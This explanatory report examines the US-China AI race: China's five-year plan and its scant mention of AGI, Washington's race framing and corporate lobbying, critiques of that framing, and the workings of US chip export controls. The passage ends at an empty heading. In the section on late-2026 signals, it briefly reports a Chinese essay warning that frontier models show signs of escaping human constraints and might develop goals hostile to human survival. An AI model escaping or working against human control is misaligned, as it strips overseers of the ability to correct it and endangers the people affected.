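China's parliament adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on March 12, 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Yet Caixin Global's *Why Beijing is playing it safe with AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The planners wrote at length about using AI in schools, hospitals, farms and government offices, but very little about AI that would match or surpass people.

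China's 15th Five-Year Plan covers general AI in half a sentence, in a list of research topics. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*, renders it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original, quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively" and says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. In a box on brain research, Euclera's translation also mentions building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

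In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, takes the phrase to mean "general-purpose" AI. She points out that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention general AI, and concludes that officials regard it as a worthwhile goal for researchers but not an urgent one. The work report did introduce the idea of an "intelligent economy", according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Zhu Song-chun, whose state-sponsored institute in Beijing works on human-level AI, presented that outlet's programme on the subject, so even one of China's best-known advocates of general AI now publicly promotes AI Plus.

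The half sentence on AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan matters because officials across the country study the plan closely. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. China's top leaders had already shown interest in April 2023, when the Politburo, a group of about two dozen of the Party's most senior leaders, called for attention to the development of general AI.

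Other parts of the plan are much more forceful. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in fields including AI. But in Euclera's translation, the passage on these measures lists integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, among longer-term research priorities such as quantum technology. The planners therefore used their most urgent language for technologies that foreign governments can cut off. Of these, only a lack of chips clearly limits Chinese AI developers. The planners promised only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which American companies are already building.

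The plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned systems and networked information, according to the defence publisher Janes. Beijing also wants a larger part in setting international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), Chinese bodies have led the development of 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities. If foreign companies adopt these standards, Chinese products will already comply with them.

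In China's published documents from 2017 to 2026, the main aims are consistently growth, self-reliance, control and military strength, with AI as a means to all four. These documents cannot rule out a secret programme to build AGI. American public documents in 1943 did not reveal the Manhattan Project. A secret programme on the scale of OpenAI's would be hard to hide completely, because it would have to compete for a very large number of advanced chips with Chinese companies that are short of them. A smaller military programme that started from a company's published model would be much easier to hide. The documents also don't show what Chinese leaders say in private, or how quickly they would change course if they came to believe that AGI was near. American leaders draw very different conclusions from the same documents.

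### What the founders say, and what they spend

Some Chinese founders are much more ambitious about AI than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has publicly said that he wants to create AGI. He told the Chinese technology site 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

Developers have also begun to talk about AI that improves itself, the step that would matter most in a race to AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not expect AI to go far beyond human ability. Wu Yongming of Alibaba is an exception because his goal is superintelligence, and Robin Li of Baidu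 is another because he gives AGI little thought.

Founders have reasons to talk like this whatever they believe. AGI attracts ambitious researchers and investors, in Beijing as in San Francisco. Spending is a better guide to what a company expects, and Chinese companies spend far less than American ones:

- In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026.
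- ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025.
- China's national AI fund has 60 billion yuan, or about $8.5 billion, according to a headline in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Microsoft will spend that much in less than three weeks.

The fund is only a small part of the state's support. Another Caixin headline, from October 2026, reports that a new state financing programme focused on the digital economy, AI and other fields had paid out 800 billion yuan (about $114 billion). Local governments add cheap land and electricity, and state banks lend heavily to technology companies. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the chips on which American companies spend much of their money. So although their lower spending shows that they are not running the same race as their American rivals, they may still want to.

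The government influences these companies mostly through prices. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, gives the example of a finance ministry proposal to treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. He writes that Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Companies can therefore pursue AGI, but they will earn money more easily by helping a hospital or a ministry use AI.

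### Signs of change in late 2026

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), in which Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it, and might even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the reference to human survival is unambiguous. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter article on November 27.

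Qing's warning about human survival takes up one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing did not call for anyone to slow down. Qing criticised "certain countries" for their repeated export controls and recommended that governments begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and public health, a modest response to such a threat. Within China, Qing's main demand was that AI remain under human control while industry keeps room to experiment.

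The essay differs sharply from Yang's article five months earlier, which described AI as a tool of production without a will of its own and warned that treating it as another mind could lead to strategic mistakes. But the two men wrote for different journals, and the Party may not have decided between them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for such risks. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that an official safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". In November, the warning reached the magazine that Party officials are expected to read.

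The government is also preparing a national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reports that on November 3 an official of the planning agency said China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for AI systems from development to retirement. China has rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots but no single national law on AI. In March the justice minister had promised only to speed up research on such a law.

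Such a law might not slow Chinese companies down. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina collection that Chinese regulators often let a technology grow until its problems become obvious, and sometimes write rules to help it grow. Driverless taxis, for example, needed permission to use public roads and rules on who pays after an accident. Chinese authorities provided both, and by March 2026 the taxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States.

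## How did Washington come to see AI as a race with China?

American officials and executives began to describe AI as a race with China within months of Beijing publishing its AI plan in July 2017. Five years later the White House adopted the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and since July 2025 its stated goal has been global dominance in AI. The people who spread the idea of a race often disagreed about what winning would mean. Companies also learned to cite the race when arguing for almost anything they wanted from the government.

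### The alarm of 2017

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, told a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was presenting the target dates in Beijing's plan as a forecast. His forecast for 2025 was wrong, because every frontier model that year was American.

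Schmidt was not alone. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as important as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Washington was also changing its mind about China in general, and that December the Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China a strategic competitor. Had relations been better, Washington might have seen the Chinese plan as ordinary industrial policy.

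The Pentagon also had a practical problem, because the best AI researchers worked for companies. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. Google did some of the work, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract.

### The Schmidt commission

Two months later Congress used the annual defence bill to set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), as the researchers' association CRA reported in *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security* (2021). Schmidt chaired it and Work was his deputy. The other 13 members included the head of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft.

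NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if nothing changed. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They feared cyberattacks, disinformation, cheap autonomous weapons and the spread of Chinese surveillance methods. They also pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's most advanced chips. The executive summary doesn't mention AGI. The commissioners were worried about the rivalry between the two states and thought AI already mattered enough to justify spending tens of billions of dollars.

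They made it easy for politicians to agree with them. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told two House subcommittees that they had drafted legislation and executive orders to go with their recommendations, and that Congress had already adopted some of their earlier proposals. The government took up their ideas on chips much more readily than their ideas on research:

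| What the commission recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing | The CHIPS Act of August 2022, with $52 billion for chips |
| Controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, together with allies | American controls in October 2022; the Netherlands and Japan added their own in 2023 |
| A lead over China of at least two generations of chips | The White House adopted a more ambitious goal in September 2022 |
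| $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026 | Federal spending stayed at a small fraction of this |
| A technology council under the vice-president | No president created one |

Some of the commissioners' employers stood to profit from this advice. A national research infrastructure built on cloud computing, for instance, would have brought business to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But few people outside those companies understood the technology well enough to advise Congress on it. Schmidt and Work also worried, correctly, that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs.

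### "As large of a lead as possible"

President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at the commission's summit in July 2021. Sullivan (2021) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that Americans had expected the internet to spread democracy and had taken their industrial advantages for granted, while China worked to make the internet serve autocracy.

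On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, an approach he called a "sliding scale". He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

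The two goals have very different effects over time. Suppose a new generation of chips appears every two years. If Washington wants to stay two generations ahead, a Chinese company can always buy a four-year-old design, and another old chip becomes available for export with every American advance. If Washington wants the largest lead it can get, it never has a reason to release the older chips, and the gap grows as American chips improve. Sullivan had gone further than the commission, which had set its target of two generations only 18 months earlier.

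He also described a new use for export controls. That year the United States and its allies had cut off Russia's supply of chips after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sullivan said the Russian military had resorted to chips from dishwashers. He concluded that, besides preventing harm, controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its forces. Three weeks later BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

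Several officials connected the commission, the think tanks and the White House. Jason Matheny, a commissioner, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Armstrong worked on their model of an AI race. In 2019 he founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre, where Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also worked. All three joined the Biden White House. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the main work on the October 2022 controls to people from this circle, though Matheny had left that summer to run the think tank RAND. Buchanan had argued at CSET in 2020 that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power was the easiest of the three for governments to restrict.

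It is hard to tell how much AGI mattered to the officials who designed those first controls. Transformer's article attributes the controls partly to the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage. Some of these officials knew Bostrom's argument that a leader needs a large enough lead to slow down, and someone who accepts it can regard a lead over China as a safety measure. But military competition is enough to explain the policy, and Sullivan did not mention AGI in his speech. He listed AI as one of several important technologies, alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and ChatGPT was not released until two months later.

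### From AGI to the American stack

After ChatGPT, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate. Transformer's article describes how these beliefs turned a general technology rivalry into a race with a finish line. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Biden warned in his farewell address in January 2025 that AI needed safeguards and said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. That week two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had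 come back to China.

Schmidt had become worried about a race to AGI. In March 2025 he, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks opposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They thought that if the United States tried to monopolise superintelligence, China might retaliate, possibly with a cyberattack. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

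Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but changed what winning meant. In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with a statement from Trump demanding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the government's summary of the plan, the way to achieve this was to build the largest AI ecosystem, because whoever had it would "set the global standards". On the day of publication, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American "technology stack", meaning chips, cloud services, models and other software that companies sell together. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said that winning meant having the world run on this stack instead of China's. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong".

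How an official should judge a sale of Nvidia chips to China depends on what the race is for. If AGI is close and the first country to build it will dominate, every chip sold helps a rival build it. If the prize is market share, a sale keeps Chinese programmers dependent on American hardware and takes a customer from Huawei. The administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of one such chip, the H20, that summer. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this angered many of Washington's national security experts, although they and the administration both wanted to beat China.

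The change was never complete. The Biden administration also wanted allies to buy American technology, and the Trump administration kept many of the controls. Trump still talks as if there were a single prize. In September 2026 he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

### What companies did with the race

The earliest known case dates from 2017, when Sam Altman began warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up, The New Yorker reported in April 2026. When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and that an official who looked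 into Altman's claim concluded it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's founders were seeking funding on that scale at the time.

OpenAI's leaders also reportedly discussed Greg Brockman's proposal to start a bidding war among world powers, including China and Russia. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to. OpenAI has called this account ridiculous and says people only discussed ideas "at a high level".

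In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used China to argue against regulation. Senators wanted to know how to protect people's privacy after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been trying to get Facebook into China. In August 2026, he was still calling for measures that would speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

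In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He publicly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, so it is unclear how much the warnings about China influenced him.

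In its March 2025 comments on the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI told the White House that the right policies would let American AI "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it with every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to more government purchases of AI. It also wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that if Chinese developers could use such data and Americans could not, the race would be over and America would have lost.

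This last argument has some force. A copyright rule that binds only American companies puts them at a disadvantage if their Chinese competitors ignore it. A safety law can have the same effect. Opponents of SB 1047, for example, worried that it would affect developers that publish their weights, a part of the market where Chinese companies were growing strong. Many executives also sincerely fear a world in which the Chinese government has the best AI. But OpenAI's copyright argument depends on a specific burden that Chinese companies would avoid, and few of the other requests involved such a burden.

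Critics see the race mainly as a way to get favours. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. But invoking China does not always work. In 2025 lobbyists who wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. The Senate rejected the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1.

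Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips so that China stays behind. Nvidia has called the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each would benefit from the policy it recommends, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

### Is the race to AGI a fiction?

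Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge has made the best-known case against the whole idea, in a 2025 paper called *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and in later work with several co-authors. He calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. There is no race unless at least two competitors are trying to win it.
2. Chinese policy does not aim at AGI, so the Chinese state is not trying to win a race to AGI.
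3. The story of such a race therefore comes from the United States, where companies use it to get money and avoid regulation.
4. If American leaders act on the story, China may begin to race in response, and the story will come true.

China's published plans support his account of Chinese policy. One of his co-authors adds in Transformer that Beijing has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state AGI project would require. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Song-chun and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

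But some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, and it is not obvious why only the state should count. The American government has no project to build AGI either, so neither country is racing if government policy is the test. The American competitors are all companies, and if companies count, DeepSeek and Zhipu are in the race too, although with much less money and fewer chips. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

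In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke partly answered this objection by saying that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. They also relied on their 2025 judgement that most Chinese advisers did not think AGI was imminent. That may be changing, since *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion in November 2026. A month earlier, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

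Americans invented only the strongest version of the AI race story, the belief that AGI is close and that the first country to build it wins everything. The broader idea of a race also had Chinese sources. The State Council's 2017 plan treats AI as an international competition, and *AI Superpowers*, one of the books that popularised the race in America, was by Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor.

### Anthropic's answer

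A country can also become dangerous without trying to win anything. If a Chinese company built the world's most capable model to sell to factories, the Chinese military could still use it. This is the most serious reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026, largely makes this kind of argument.

Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure, whatever the developer's reasons for building it.

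The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington has done too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has put them to use faster across its economy and armed forces and sells cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic thinks the first future is within reach because China is so short of chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

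Anthropic divides the competition into four parts, of which it considers the first the most important: the capability of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It objects to the word "race" because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", though it also uses the word itself, writing that "the race for global AI leadership is in large part a race for compute". Ó hÉigeartaigh's allies make much the same objection, and critics of the race in Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks too easily for anyone to finish first.

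Anthropic argues that a large American lead would also make AI safer, because if Chinese developers were close behind, American companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

The Oxford model supports part of this. If enmity is total and the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead. An American team with a capability of 0.70 chooses a safety of 0.30 against a Chinese team at 0.40, and 0.60 if the Chinese team falls to 0.10. But if there is a second American team at 0.65, the leader's safety drops to 0.05 and stays there however far the Chinese team falls behind, because the nearest rival is now American. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google. These companies may fear one another less than they fear Beijing, which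 would help somewhat, but a lead over China would improve safety mainly if American companies agreed to use it for that purpose or the government made them.

The danger from Chinese capabilities is therefore a good reason to protect American models from theft and watch Chinese progress closely, and it is at least an argument for chip controls. But it is a poor reason to take fewer precautions, since the United States has more time to be careful if China is not rushing.

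### Could the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race will start one. Experts at a Cambridge project led by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, gave a similar warning in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. They said the race framing was powerful because it could become self-fulfilling. International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind.

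There is some evidence for this. When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. But Beijing has now heard Americans talk about an AI race for nine years and seen them act on it for four, and its published plans still contain almost nothing about AGI. It has responded mostly by trying to make its own chips. Either American talk of a race has less effect on China than critics fear, or Chinese leaders do not yet believe that reaching AGI would decide the race.

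Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, even if correct, applies only to the race to AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete commercially without any story about China. He and Loke also write that some rivalry between the two states is inevitable for now. Other critics make similar distinctions. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that competition with China is real but thinks the story about AGI is incomplete. Kulacki (2025) argues in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that the two countries have different goals.

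### Does being first matter?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions the assumption, shared by most of these people, that a country becomes the leading economic power by inventing the most important technology or dominating the newest industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have usually done so by spreading a general-purpose technology, one useful in nearly every industry, through their whole economy. This takes decades and depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant scientists.

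Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, from the late 18th century, historians often credit Britain's rise to its cotton mills. Ding credits the spread of machinery across many trades. French science was at least as good, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines.
- In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But it was the United States that overtook Britain as the most productive economy. It spread machine tools and standardised parts through its factories, and its universities and technical schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.
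- In the third, in the late 20th century, Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, partly because American companies put computers to use more widely and American universities trained more software engineers.

Schmidt's commissioners denied in 2021 that AI was even comparable to "a general-purpose technology like electricity". China's planning agency compares it to electricity, the steam engine and the internet. If Ding is right, China's AI Plus policy is aimed at something more important than the frontier. But he has also argued that China is much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, so having the right target may not be enough.

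Like Ding, Trump administration officials speak of diffusion, but they mostly mean selling American chips and models to other countries. By Ding's account, such exports matter less than whether ordinary American factories and hospitals use AI well, whoever made the model. Germany, for example, sold dyes all over the world without becoming the leading economy.

Three cases is a small sample, and people had to install all three technologies and learn how to use them. AI might spread faster, because a capable system can help install itself. If it can also do research, the country that has it first might pull ahead in other technologies before a rival catches up. Some military uses also don't depend on AI spreading through the economy. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones "in weeks, not years". Ding's history is therefore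 a better guide to which country will be richer in 2050 than to which could break into the other's power grid next year.

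## How do US export controls on AI work, and how have they changed?

US export controls on AI mostly restrict chips. A company that wants to supply an advanced AI chip to China, or to a Chinese company elsewhere, needs a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips in October 2022, to keep them from China's military and surveillance agencies. It has since extended the controls to memory chips, more countries and rented computing power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted who could use two American AI models. But President Trump has let Nvidia apply to sell chips to China that are more than three times as powerful as the 2022 limit, in return for a share of the revenue.

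### The companies behind a chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has no factories. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using light to print patterns onto discs of silicon, layer upon layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the droplets give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fortieth that of green light. One machine costs around $200 million.

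TSMC also needs equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Nvidia's engineers use design software mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. The finished processor sits beside stacks of very fast memory made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Demand for AI chips has exceeded the supply of memory and packaging, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

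China has companies in all of these businesses, but to match Nvidia's best chips it would have to catch up in nearly all of them at once. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld a licence since 2019.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to goods in the United States and to American goods anywhere in the world. They can also apply to a foreign product that contains enough controlled American parts, usually 25% by value for China. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, they can even apply to a product with no American parts if it was designed with American software or made with American equipment. Since every leading chip factory uses American equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for almost any advanced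 chip.

The US government first saw how much damage export controls could do when it used them against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran. In April 2018 BIS found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE needed American chips for its phones and network equipment, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. Trump then lifted the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine, new management and American compliance monitors.

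BIS learned how to restrict foreign factories through its controls on Huawei, a much larger Chinese company. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But Huawei designed many of its own chips, and TSMC could still make them in Taiwan because they contained too little American content to require a licence. In May 2020 BIS closed this gap with a direct product rule written for Huawei alone, and in August it widened the rule to cover chips designed by other companies. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

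Both cases concerned individual companies that the US government accused of specific misconduct. The October 2022 controls applied the same legal reach to all of China, whether or not the buyer had done anything wrong.

### The test of October 2022

BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a product needs a licence, without publishing a rule. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia such a letter about its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. The general rule followed on October 7. To decide which chips it covered, BIS needed a measure that would work for any manufacturer's product, and it chose one that it later called total processing performance (TPP):

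TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to represent a number. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, counts as two operations. The A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the A100 works twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much (624 × 8), so its score is the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

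Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing*, 2022). The A100 scores 4% above the first threshold and exactly meets the second, so BIS evidently designed the test around that chip.

BIS would normally refuse a licence. It also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for factories able to make advanced chips. Americans could not help such factories without a licence, even if the equipment was foreign. Without this ban, engineers from American equipment companies could have kept China's new factories running.

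The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives its official purpose as keeping advanced computing from China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons programme, intelligence agencies and mass surveillance. BIS cited AI as one of several reasons for the rule, noting that China meant to lead the world in it by 2030, a goal the State Council had announced in 2017. The rule also served an aim that its opening explanation doesn't mention, which Jake Sullivan had set out three weeks earlier: maintaining "as large of a lead as possible". It served that aim well because its limits did not rise as chips improved, and it covered peaceful Chinese customers as well as the army.

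### The H800 and the rule of October 2023

Nvidia soon began selling legal replacements in China, the A800 and the H800. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both TPP and data transfer speed, so the H800 didn't need one even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

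The slower connection did slow training, because the thousands of chips that train one model have to combine their results after every adjustment of the weights, and they spend more of their time waiting. But engineers can rearrange the work so that the chips communicate less, or calculate while data is in transit. BIS concluded that the new chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train models, as CSET explains.

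On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the communication test, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Customers could have avoided this limit by buying more of a smaller chip, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needed a licence if its TPP was 1,600 or more. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four smaller chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but would still have needed a licence because its density would have been about 19, the same as the original's.

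BIS also set lower thresholds for mid-range data-centre chips. Exporters needed a licence, or at least had to notify BIS in advance, if a chip had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The table applies both versions of the test to Nvidia's chips, using approximate densities.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Gigabytes per second to other chips | Performance density | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
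|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a TPP 32 points below one limit and a performance density just under another. The rule also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia sold a slightly slower version in China.

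Chip designers complained that the rules were too complicated and had come without warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. This was a fair point, but BIS also gave them time to buy chips by taking a year to restrict the H800.

In the same document, BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. BIS would usually approve sales to local customers there, but wanted to know where the chips went. The stated purpose was still military, but AI models had become more central to it. BIS argued that China wanted to train them in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

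### Memory, factories and third countries

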